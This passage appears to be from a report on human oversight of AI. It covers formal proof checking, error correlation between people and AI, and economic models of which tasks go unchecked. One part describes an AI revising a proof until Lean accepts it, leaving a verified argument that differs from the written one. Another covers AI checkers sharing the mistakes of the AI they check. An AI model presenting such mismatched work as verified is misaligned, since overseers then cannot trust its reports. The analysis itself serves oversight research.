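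Until recently, formal checking was too laborious to help much. Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. AI has therefore made it easier both to find proofs and to write them in a form that a machine can check.

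Ordinary review remains weaker than formal proof checking. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, reports that three papers from OpenAI's release have already been retracted over a sign error, and that none of them had Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues".

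Some mathematicians doubt that a machine's check gives people knowledge. Benjamin Friedman, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results verified in Lean but considers this basically an appeal to authority. He would say he knew a result was true only after studying it and convincing himself. He has a point, since Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let a false statement pass. But trusting Lean is very different from trusting the AI that wrote the proof. The same small checker handles every proof, so when people find and fix a fault in it, the fix applies to all of them.

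DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge when mathematicians read it, criticise it, generalise it and absorb it into their work, and that a flood of unreadable proofs will exhaust the limited attention they have for this. This seems right about understanding, but it doesn't show that the theorems are wrong. For oversight, knowing that an answer is correct is very useful even when nobody knows why. But people need some understanding to tell whether the machine has answered the question they meant to ask.

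### What people still have to check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement matches the theorem they care about. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone might write in Lean that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

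That mistake would soon become apparent, because Lean would reject every attempted proof. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required *n* to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no number would meet the condition. The statement would then be trivially true, because it covers no cases, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

A mathematician who knows Lean can read the Fermat statement in seconds, but other statements depend on long chains of definitions. The AI company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The Xena post estimates that about 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial to the statement's meaning, and its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups carefully. By far the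 best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

People can also make the simpler mistake of assuming that Lean has checked more than it has. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code (roughly 13 percent), the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw the Lean code and looked no further would be wrong about what it established in these cases.

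Even when the statement is translated correctly, Lean may have checked a different argument from the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish finding any Lean proof of a correctly translated theorem from the much harder task of faithfully translating every definition and step in a paper. An AI can do the first even if the written proof contains a mistake, because it can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. The theorem can still be true, but someone who reads the paper to understand it may be studying an argument that nobody has verified.

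Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of written mathematics is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program will stop. The result concerns the worst cases, and most theorem statements are much easier to interpret, but it suggests that people can't leave all the checking of translations to a machine.

The same issue has more practical consequences in software. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing tries only some inputs, while a proof covers all of them within its stated limits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash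 Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the tested programs finish normally, without crashes, memory errors or failed internal checks.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes proofs written for a proof checker called Rocq. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long for a program of 18,000 instructions, so no person could review it by reading it. The verification work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

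But a program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. An image library that turned every photograph upside down could satisfy all of these properties. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty will be specifying what the software should do and modelling the world it runs in. Their employer sells verification services and benefits if customers agree, but the image library example suggests they are right.

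Claim 2 therefore still applies in a weaker form. People who could never have found a proof can rely on a machine to check it, but those who don't understand the subject may also miss a bad definition. And many tasks have no complete formal statement to check against. The lawyer could specify that no two clauses in her contract may set different notice periods, but she would struggle to state in Lean that the contract protects her client's interests.

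### The verifier's law

Wei uses the asymmetry to predict that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. This "verifier's law", if true, should reassure anyone worried about blind spots. In reinforcement learning, an AI attempts a task many times and a scoring system rewards the better attempts, so training goes fastest where scoring is easy and reliable. NOTA6 lists Wei's five conditions: there is an objectively right answer, checking it takes seconds, the scorer can check many answers at once, the score closely tracks quality, and the score can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them.

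If the law holds, AI should become strongest on the tasks where its output is easiest to check. Complement training would then direct AI to tasks that people do badly but have good ways of checking. The recent results in mathematics and software fit this pattern well, because the problems are hard for people and a machine can score the answers.

Developers may be able to verify an AI's answers during training even when users can't verify its answers later. *rethinking verifiability* separates problems that come with their own test, such as a coding task with test cases, from problems that someone can score only with privileged information, such as competition mathematics with an answer key. An AI can learn from thousands of problems with keys and then work on one that has no key. Similarly, a developer could train a diagnostic system on old scans from patients whose illnesses later became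 clear. A doctor who uses it on a new patient has the scan and the AI's answer, but not the later history.

An automatic score may also cover only part of what people want. The Unique Games paper may be an example. Its proof is correct, and Lean could confirm that, but Lean doesn't score the explanation, which Moshkovitz found confusing and full of irrelevant citations.

People also use AI systems for tasks that developers don't score. A company that adopts an AI because it writes excellent code may soon ask it for business plans, whose results take years to arrive. Some of the AI's skill probably carries over, which is why people will want to use it there, but the law doesn't imply that enough of it does. The law predicts that AI will tend to be less reliable on tasks without good scorers, and people are also poor at noticing its errors on many of those tasks. So the law is a reason to expect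 fewer blind spots among the tasks that AI masters first, but it gives little reason to expect fewer among the tasks people use AI for next.

### A larger share of fewer errors

A second invented example includes both easy and hard tasks. Of 100 tasks, 50 are easy for people, who notice 90 percent of an AI's errors on them. The other 50 are hard, and people notice only 30 percent of the errors. An imitating AI does all 100 tasks, while a complementary AI does only the 50 hard ones and leaves the easy ones to people.

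| | Imitating AI, easy tasks | Imitating AI, hard tasks | Complementary AI, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Error rate | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| Errors | 2.5 | 20 | 5 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Unseen errors | 0.25 | 14 | 3.5 |

The imitating AI makes 22.5 errors, of which people miss 14.25, or 63 percent. The complementary AI makes 5 errors, of which people miss 3.5, or 70 percent. The number of missed errors therefore falls by three-quarters. The share rises only because the complementary AI does not do the easy tasks, where people catch most errors. On the hard tasks, people check both AIs equally well.

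If *e* is the complementary AI's error rate on the hard tasks, it loses its advantage when

50 × *e* × 0.7 = 14.25,

which gives an *e* of about 41 percent. This ignores the errors people make on the easy tasks they now do themselves. If they also err on 5 percent of these and colleagues catch 90 percent of the mistakes, another 0.25 errors go unseen and the threshold becomes exactly 40 percent, the imitating AI's own error rate on the hard tasks. With equal detection rates, then, the complementary AI leaves fewer unseen errors as long as it is better at the hard tasks than the imitating AI.

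Its errors could also be harder to spot. But even if people noticed none of them, 5 would go unseen, still far fewer than 14.25. The threshold would then be 28.5 percent. With the figures in the table, heavier use would again cancel the advantage, in this case beyond about 200 hard tasks.

It is hard to tell which side of the threshold an AI is on. An AI with an error rate of 41 percent would make about 20 errors on the 50 hard tasks, and reviewers would notice about 6. A manager who believed that reviewers catch 90 percent of errors, as they do on the easy tasks, would conclude that the AI had made about 7. She would estimate its error rate at 14 percent and think it far better than the imitating AI, even though it had no advantage left. To correct the estimate, she would need to know how often her reviewers miss errors on hard tasks, and measuring that requires hard tasks with known answers.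 A proof checker can establish whether a proof is correct, but she may have to wait years to find out whether a business plan was sound.

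## When different errors help the person who decides

A checker's detection rate depends on where her own errors fall, as well as on how many she makes. The pathologist who caught 6 of the AI's 10 errors was equally likely to be right whether the AI was right or wrong. In practice she may do worse on the slides that mislead the AI, or better. Error correlation measures this. At 0, human and AI errors coincide only by chance. Above 0 they coincide more often than that, and below 0 less often. If both keep the same accuracy and only the correlation changes, 100 slides turn out roughly like this:

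| Error correlation | AI errors she catches (of 10) | Correct answers she disputes (of 90) | Slides both get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 9 | 39 | 1 |
| 0 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 33 | 7 |

Complementarity also depends on how much the errors of the human and the AI overlap. When both are wrong on a yes-or-no question, nobody can get the right answer by choosing between them. If their errors had a correlation of −0.2, someone who always picked the right answer when either gave it would get 99 slides right, but only 93 at a correlation of 0.2.

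But the pathologist won't always choose correctly. When the correlation between her errors and the AI's is −0.2, they disagree on 48 slides, and she is right on only 9 of them. If she always went with her own answer, accuracy would still fall from 90 percent to 60. To do better than 90 percent, she needs some way to tell those 9 slides from the other 39.

When the answers are numbers, she can also choose a value between them. If she estimates 8, the AI estimates 12 and the truth is 10, the average is right, while either answer alone is off by 2. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proves that the gain from averaging depends on whether the human's estimate differs from the AI's in the direction of the truth.

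### Combining answers when the error pattern is known

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) examines the easier case, where there are data on how human and machine errors are related. In the study, 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 classes, such as bears and ovens, and rated their confidence. Five image classifiers labelled the same photographs, and a statistical model combined the answers in pairs. The scores underlying the answers had a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. A second opinion from a machine could therefore help more than one from another person, even if the machine was less accurate.

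Steyvers and colleagues used a different test for complementarity, in which a person paired with a machine had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. The mixed pairs passed only when the person and the machine were fairly close in accuracy. The theory predicts that the gap can be wider if human and machine answers are uncorrelated, but a large enough gap still rules complementarity out. When the gap is very large, more correlation can help, because a formula can use the weaker partner's answer to estimate the error in the stronger one's, which a person is unlikely to do in her head.

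The gains can be large when the partners are well matched. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers report an image task on which people had an error rate of 4.62 percent, a classifier 6.10 percent, and the two combined 2.85 percent. Their formula uses how often people mistake one class for another and how far to trust the classifier's stated confidence. As few as ten labeled pictures were enough to estimate both. In one case, a person mistook a bear for a dog, the classifier's corrected probability for "bear" was 78 percent, and the combination chose "bear" with a probability of 74 percent.

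Confidence is one way to tell which disagreements to act on. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts, one real and one with altered results. Three Llama 2 language models, already old by then, were slightly better than human experts at picking the real one. Adding a person still improved every team of models when a formula weighted each answer by its confidence. When the formula ignored confidence, adding a person no longer helped reliably. On distorted photographs, ignoring confidence did not harm teams that included a person.

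In all three studies a formula combined the answers, so the results show what information the answers contained, not what a person would have done with it. Steyvers and colleagues still conclude that AI systems should be designed to give advice that is accurate and as independent as possible from human judgement. They contrast this with research that builds models to mimic how people think. Under their theory, an AI trained to imitate its user would usually be a poor source of second opinions, even if it did the job well alone.

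### When the person is unsure how good the AI is

A formula fitted to known answers is no help to a scientist who wants to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. She can easily ask a language model for hundreds of forecasts and compare them with her own, but she has to run the experiments to find out which are right. Byun and Wilder (2026) study when such a person can be sure of benefiting from the AI in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*.

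Let θ be the unknown quantity, φH the human's estimate and φAI the AI's. Each estimate contains a normally distributed error, and the loss is the average squared difference between the final estimate and θ. The person knows how much each estimate varies and how closely the two move together. She does not know the AI's covariance with the truth, which measures how strongly its estimates rise and fall with θ, but she assumes it is at least δ. Let γ be the largest covariance between her errors and the AI's that she considers possible.

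If δ is positive and γ is zero or negative, she can always find a rule that beats ignoring the AI, however good or bad the AI turns out to be within her assumptions. If γ is positive, she can lean towards the AI with a guaranteed gain only when

γ < δ · Var(φH | θ) / Var(φH),

where Var(φH | θ) is the variance that remains in her estimate once θ is fixed, and so measures her own noise.

The rule adds a multiple *b* of the AI's estimate to hers. This changes her loss by

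*b*² · Var(φAI) − 2*b* · Cov(θ − φH, φAI).

The first term is the loss from adding a noisy number, and the second is the benefit, which depends on the covariance between the AI's estimate and her error, θ − φH. In the worst case she allows for, that covariance equals the limit on γ minus γ. The largest gain this rule can guarantee is the square of that difference, divided by Var(φAI).

Suppose Var(θ) = 1, Var(φH) = 0.5, Var(φAI) = 1 and δ = 0.4. Byun and Wilder scale φH to be the person's best guess, so Var(φH) is larger when she is better informed. Her loss when working alone is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Var(φH | θ) is 0.25, so the limit on γ is 0.4 × 0.25/0.5 = 0.2. If γ is 0, adding a fifth of the AI's estimate to her own reduces her loss by at least 0.04. The guaranteed reduction falls to 0.01 if γ is 0.1 and to zero if γ is 0.2.

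The condition simplifies to δ > Cov(φH, φAI) when the model's other quantities are fixed. In other words, she has to be sure that the AI follows the truth more closely than it follows her.

Much of the harm here comes from uncertainty about how closely the AI's estimates track the truth. Suppose their covariance with her estimates is 0.4. If their covariance with the truth is 0.6, adding a fifth of the AI's estimate to her own reduces her loss from 0.5 to 0.46. If it is 0.3, the same rule raises her loss to 0.58. If she knew it was 0.3, she could still gain a little by subtracting a small fraction of the AI's estimate instead. But if she knows only that the covariance with the truth lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, any adjustment in either direction could raise her loss.

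Byun and Wilder extend the result to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to run an experiment. Their cautious rule overturns the person's decision only when the AI's evidence would justify doing so even under the most pessimistic assumption she allows. They also prove a version for errors that are not normally distributed.

If a less skilled person takes her place, with Var(φH) = 0.2 and a loss of 0.8 when working alone, the limit on γ rises to 0.32. At γ = 0.1 the guaranteed gain is about 0.05, nearly five times the more skilled person's. The assumptions about the AI's accuracy and about shared errors haven't changed, so the case for relying on the AI is stronger only because she is less skilled. Byun and Wilder see this as a move towards automation. It is also a concern for oversight, because the person with the most reason to rely on the AI has the poorest estimate of her own to compare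 with its answer. This concern applies mainly to work like reading slides, where checking means forming an independent answer.

Complementarity requires the person and the AI together to outperform each of them alone, so a guaranteed gain over the person working alone is not enough. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can often beat their unaided performance just by following a more accurate AI, which raises the question of why they should be involved. Suppose the less skilled person sets γ at 0, and the AI's covariance with the truth is really 0.8. Her cautious rule gives a loss of about 0.44, while ignoring her own estimate and using only the AI's, suitably scaled, would give 0.36. She does better than she would alone, but she would need to see more outcomes to learn that she would do better still by using only the AI's estimate.

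### Do people and models make different forecasting errors?

Byun and Wilder tested whether current models meet their condition, using OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, both from 2025. One test used 181 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark for predicting future events, and the other used the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Human and model errors were positively correlated in both tests, at 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on the survey experiments.

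The ForecastBench figure may exaggerate how similarly people and the model reason. Two forecasters who answer 50 percent to every yes-or-no question make identical errors, even if they have nothing else in common. The scores are also strange, because the average squared error was 0.514 for the human forecasts and 0.451 for the model's, while answering 50 percent every time would score no worse than 0.25. The survey experiments, where the correlation was modest, seem to be the better evidence.

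The researchers then tried to change the pattern with prompts that asked the models to predict the human error and correct for it, to reason differently from people or from their own first attempt, or to do without background information. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. It fell to −0.338 on the survey experiments when the prompt asked for "an unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters.

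Under that prompt, the model's own squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351. Combining its forecasts with the human ones still gave an error of 0.0049, compared with 0.0051 under the ordinary prompt and 0.0052 for the human forecasts alone. So an unreasonable forecast can slightly improve the result when a formula combines it with human forecasts. But it is a bad forecast to show a person, who would be right to reject it on its own merits. Another prompt told the model to aim too high whenever people were likely to guess too low. A reviewer can't sensibly check answers like these one at a time, because they are useful only when combined with the human error they are meant to cancel.

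The right combination also varied by subject. Byun and Wilder fitted a formula to all but one of the survey topics, then applied it to the omitted topic. On immigration attitudes, its squared error was about six times that of a formula fitted to the topic itself, while on several other topics the difference was small. Someone who has learned when to trust an AI on one subject may therefore misjudge when to trust it on another, possibly without warning.

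### Counting the same evidence twice

A person who knows exactly how accurate the AI is can still make worse decisions with it than without it if she overlooks the evidence they share. A doctor might read an AI's diagnosis, which already takes a blood test into account, and then adjust it for the same blood test. Psychologists and economists call this correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they are not.

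Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person and an AI who each average some of the clues in a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Precision, written τ, is one divided by the variance of the error, so better information has higher precision. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τH that of the person's clues and τA that of the AI's, and let *T* be the sum of all three. A person who neglects the overlap has an average squared error of

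1/*T* + 2λτA/*T*².

The first term is the error she would have if the two sources really were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. With τ₀ and τH both equal to 1 and an overlap of 0.67, the errors are:

| AI precision (τA) | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, neglecting overlap | Person with AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
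| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.2 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.470 | 0.438 |

A weak AI makes the neglectful person's decisions slightly worse, because it gives her little new evidence and more of the old evidence to double-count. A strong AI does better alone than with her. In this example, complementarity exists only when the AI's precision is between about 0.68 and 1.10.

That middle range exists only at intermediate overlap. When the person already has less than half of the AI's clues, even a weak AI helps her, and only the upper limit on its ability remains. With the precisions in this example, an overlap above 0.75 leaves no level of AI ability at which the two together beat both working alone. Waiting for better models trained on the same kinds of information doesn't help either. Amin and colleagues argue that these models will gain clues she has and clues she lacks in about the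 same proportions, so the overlap will stay roughly constant unless the AI gets a new source of information, such as a sensor.

In this model, the AI alone eventually does better than a person using it, but only because people misuse it. A person who allows for the overlap always improves the result. A hospital that compared average errors might therefore remove the doctor when training her would have worked better. It would also lose a check on the AI. The model leaves out the value of that check because it treats the AI's accuracy as known and includes no sudden failures for her to catch.

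In practice, people seem both to misjudge the AI and to double-count evidence. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and neglected how far those predictions depended on the same information as their own. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance.

Neglecting overlap and trusting the AI too little can partly offset each other. In the model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), when the overlap exceeds 0.5, a worker who neglects it but otherwise trusts the AI fully can become less accurate as the AI gets stronger. If she gives the AI half the weight it deserves, this can happen only when the overlap exceeds 0.75. Persuading her to trust the AI more without also teaching her about overlap could therefore make her decisions worse.

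Correlation neglect is a particular problem for checking because it makes agreement look like confirmation. If a lawyer and an AI both take the wrong expiry date for a contract from the client's summary, they will agree. The lawyer will then feel surer of the date, though the AI has given her no new evidence for it.

### Training for different errors

Byun and Wilder conclude that developers should explicitly train models to provide complementary information, because prompting is unreliable. Amin and colleagues also recommend training AI to predict what people miss. Guo and colleagues' ComplLLM system is a step in this direction. In 2020, Wilder's team trained small classifiers whose errors shifted towards cases that people got right.

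If such training succeeds, it could make an AI's errors easier to catch, not harder, as people worry complement training will. At the earlier detection rates of 90 percent on easy tasks and 30 percent on hard ones, people would notice about 4 of an AI's 10 errors if 8 were on hard tasks and 2 on easy ones. If training shifted the errors so that 8 were on easy tasks and 2 on hard ones, people would notice about 8, even though the AI would be no more accurate overall.

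But the benefit depends on people still checking the easy tasks. If an organisation gives the AI only the hard ones, people again catch 30 percent of its errors. Fewer errors go unseen, though, because the AI makes 2 on those tasks instead of 8.

People also have to form their own view before the AI influences it. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors on oversight tasks, and found that the errors overlapped more when people had a model's help. An AI trained to compensate for the mistakes people make unaided could at first have errors that are negatively correlated with theirs, then lose that advantage as users adopt its answers.

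Reducing the overlap in evidence protects people from double-counting, but they need shared evidence to follow an AI's reasoning. Suppose an AI's estimate differs from a doctor's because of a drug interaction she didn't know about. If the AI names the interaction, she can look it up, but if it gives only the estimate, she knows that they disagree and has no new way to find out who is right.

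## Economic models of what is automated and what is checked

A doctor can look up a drug interaction that an AI has pointed out, but this takes time that she could spend on other patients. Even people who can check an AI's work well may not do so, because they expect the effort to outweigh the benefit. Several recent economic models include the choice of whether to check AI output, as well as the more familiar choice of which tasks to automate. In these models, AI output can go unchecked even when nobody has trained the AI to be strong where people are weak.

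Economists usually study automation with task-based models, which treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A lawyer, for example, might find precedents, draft clauses and advise clients. Firms give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. When machines improve, they take over some tasks and workers receive a smaller share of income. When new technology creates tasks that need people, the workers' share grows, so the overall effect depends on which happens faster. Checking plays little part in most of these models. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, object that economists tend to assume cheap machine output turns directly into value.

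### AI that creates new expert tasks

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, use the task-based approach to ask which technologies make human expertise more valuable. They distinguish five kinds:

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall |
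| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Could rise or fall |
| Automating | A robot installs the cables | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | A pulse oximeter lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents |
| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks need specialist installers | Rises |

Better tools can lower wages if prices fall faster than output grows, as may happen in cable installation. Only technologies that create new tasks count as "unambiguously pro-worker". Acemoglu and colleagues think such tasks are by far the main reason two centuries of automation have not pushed labour's share of income towards zero. More than six in ten workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

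They think the market supplies too little AI of this kind. Workers whose knowledge is essential can claim part of a firm's profits, so managers may prefer a tool that makes those workers replaceable, even if it lowers productivity. This resembles Brynjolfsson's point about who owns knowledge. The leading AI firms have also built their businesses around selling automation, and many researchers see the field's highest goal as building machines that surpass people at everything.

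The economist Gans finds a paradox in Acemoglu and colleagues' definition of pro-worker technology. Such technology is supposed to expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is usually valuable because few people have it. Both can happen if demand for a skill grows faster than the number of people who have it, as it can for fibre-optic installers. Gans's comparison with education is harder to answer. Universal schooling also levels expertise, and it reduced the advantage of people who could already read, but hardly anyone thinks it was bad for workers. He adds that nobody can reliably predict which category a tool will fall into. An AI teaching aid might make teachers' skills more valuable, or it might let many more people teach. He also thinks the market failures don't clearly lead to the policies that Acemoglu and colleagues recommend.

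Someone educated in a subject keeps that knowledge when a tool goes wrong, but a technician who can read an oximeter may have no other way of telling that its reading is false. Two technologies can therefore both narrow gaps in expertise while having opposite effects on the number of people able to check the work.

The five-way framework doesn't include checking, though the argument depends on it in places. Acemoglu and colleagues say that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless, while a collaboration tool, such as a stethoscope, can be useful without being infallible. But an AI assistant may give a doctor the diagnosis itself instead of sounds to interpret. An imperfect assistant is safe only if its user notices enough of its mistakes. One of their real examples, Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers, reportedly halved the time engineers needed for maintenance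 reports. The engineers can correct its recommendations, but Acemoglu and colleagues give no figures on how many errors the engineers catch.

Their imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics show that AI can make workers' expertise more valuable while leaving few people able to check its advice. One tool gives such detailed instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" can follow them, so nobody on the spot would be able to judge them. Another advises trained mechanics and helps them reach expert level sooner, so it also trains future checkers. A third helps mechanics move into spacecraft maintenance. Hardly anyone does that work yet, so newcomers don't compete with incumbents, which makes this tool the clearest case of pro-worker AI. It also means that few experienced people would be around to notice if the tool's advice was wrong.

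### When automation outruns checking

Catalini and colleagues put the cost of checking at the centre of their model. Number all tasks *i* from 0 to 1 in order of how hard they are for a machine. Let *K* be computing power combined with the knowledge that AI can draw on, *w* the wage, *S* people's stock of experience and *t*(*i*) the feedback latency of task *i*. The two costs are

cost to automate = *i*/*K*

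cost to check = *w* · *t*(*i*)/*S*.

Firms automate a task when a machine can do it for less than the wage (*i*/*K* < *w*). They can afford to check the task when checking costs less than a budget *B*.

Catalini and colleagues treat checking as more costly when feedback is slow. An expert can read a business plan in an afternoon, but she remains responsible for her verdict until it is clear whether she was right, and they count that liability as part of the cost. Experience reduces this cost because an expert can foresee some outcomes without waiting for them.

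The two conditions give four zones:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Tasks in the runaway risk zone are oversight blind spots, since AI does them and nobody checks the results.

Suppose *w* and *S* are both 1, *B* is 0.5, and feedback latency rises with difficulty, so that *t*(*i*) = *i*. People can then afford to check the easier half of all tasks. At a *K* of 0.6, firms automate 60 percent of tasks and leave 10 percent automated but unchecked. At a *K* of 0.9, those shares rise to 90 and 40 percent. If *S* then falls to 0.8, people can afford to check only 40 percent of tasks, and the share automated but unchecked rises to 50 percent.

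The unchecked share grows because *K* has grown and *S* has not. In the step from 10 to 40 percent, people haven't become worse at anything, and no developer has aimed the AI at human weaknesses. An AI trained purely by imitation would produce the same result if its costs fell as fast.

The wage affects both decisions. If *w* rises from 1 to 1.2 while *K* is 0.6, firms automate 72 percent of tasks because people are more expensive, but they can afford to check only about 42 percent. The share of tasks that are automated but unchecked triples from 10 to about 30 percent.

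These results depend on firms automating whenever a machine is cheaper, even when they can't check its work. A cautious firm might keep people on a task if it couldn't check the machine's work. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will often accept the risk because other people bear part of the damage. This is plausible for a company whose faulty software harms its customers years later, but less so for a hospital that expects to be sued.

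#### Which tasks come first

The example also assumes that AI first masters the tasks with the fastest feedback. The unchecked share varies considerably with this assumption. The middle row below spreads latencies evenly between 0 and 1 at every level of difficulty, and the bottom row reverses the original order.

| Feedback latency | Unchecked at *K* = 0.6 | Unchecked at *K* = 0.9 | Unchecked at *K* = 0.9, *S* = 0.8 |
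|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with difficulty, *t* = *i* | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Unrelated to difficulty | 30% | 45% | 54% |
| Falls with difficulty, *t* = 1 − *i* | 50% | 50% | 60% |

Catalini and colleagues summarise the danger with a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that firms can afford to automate minus the share that people can afford to check. That gap is 10, 40 and 50 points in the three columns, in every row. It equals the unchecked share only in the top row. In the other rows it is smaller, because it also subtracts tasks that people could afford to check but no machine does yet. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the risk comes from the unchecked tasks themselves, but they still use the gap to measure it.

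Wei's verifier's law predicts that AI will first master the tasks that are easiest to verify, as in the top row. Complement training could move the economy towards the bottom row if the tasks people do badly are also the ones with slow feedback. At a *K* of 0.6, that would raise the unchecked share from 10 to 50 percent. But once *K* reaches 1 and firms automate everything, half of all tasks are unchecked in every row. In this model, complement training could therefore make blind spots appear sooner without increasing their final number. If AI stops improving before *K* reaches 1, the order in which tasks are automated still affects how many go unchecked.

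The model can't represent the worry about complement training more directly because *S* is the same for every task, so people in the model have no particular weak spots. Difficulty in the model also means difficulty for machines, which may have little to do with what people find hard.

#### How experience disappears

*S* can fall because people learn to check partly by doing routine work. Catalini and colleagues call this problem the "missing junior loop". A junior lawyer who drafts simple contracts learns which clauses tend to go wrong, and a firm that automates the drafting may find twenty years later that it has no senior lawyers able to review it. If *M* is the time people spend on routine work, *P* the time they spend practising and *f* the rate at which experience fades, *S* eventually settles at

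*S* = (*M* + *P*)/*f*.

Suppose *f* is 0.5, people spend half their time on routine work, and they do no separate practice, so *S* is 1, as in the original example. If AI takes over 60 percent of the routine work, *M* falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and *S* eventually falls to 0.4. With *K* at 0.6 and latency rising with difficulty, people can afford to check only 20 percent of tasks, and the unchecked share rises from 10 to 40 percent without any further improvement in AI.

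Practice could keep *S* at 1, but *M* and *P* would have to add up to 0.5 again, so people would spend every hour that automation saved them on practice. This assumes that an hour of practice teaches as much as an hour of work. Catalini and colleagues hope that AI-generated simulations will teach faster than ordinary jobs do, which would let people keep some of the saved time.

The equation is probably also too pessimistic in assuming that time spent checking adds nothing to experience. A lawyer who reviews AI drafts all day presumably learns something about contracts, though perhaps less than she would by writing them. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI as evidence that the loop is breaking. The fall suggests that firms need fewer juniors, but it can't yet show how good the remaining ones will be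 at checking.

Experienced people may also speed up automation by checking AI output. When a lawyer corrects an AI's draft, her correction becomes training data, which raises *K*. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". Each expert has reason to accept well-paid checking work, because a competitor with similar knowledge would take it if she refused. Her checking makes the current output safer, but it also expands the set of tasks that someone will have to check later.

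Catalini and colleagues suggest that pay may rise faster than expertise, which complicates the effect of losing experience. If a checker with twice the experience earns four times as much per hour, she needs half the time but costs twice as much overall. Taken literally, this makes inexperienced checkers cheaper, which reverses the earlier result. Scarcity could still push up the price of the remaining experts, but the simple model leaves this out because it holds *w* fixed.

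#### What the gap leaves out

Firms could appear to close the gap by having AI check AI. The cost of a check then depends on computing power and falls as *K* rises. If the cost is 0.3/*K*, a check costs 0.5 when *K* is 0.6, which is just too much for the budget, and 0.33 when *K* is 0.9. At the higher value of *K*, every task counts as affordable to check, and the unchecked share drops from 40 percent to zero. But if the two systems make the same mistakes, the checker will approve many of the errors. Catalini and colleagues represent this by multiplying the rate at which AI departs from human intentions by a large factor. They assume the size of that factor rather than estimating it, so the model can't be used to distinguish a nearly useless AI checker from a fairly good one.

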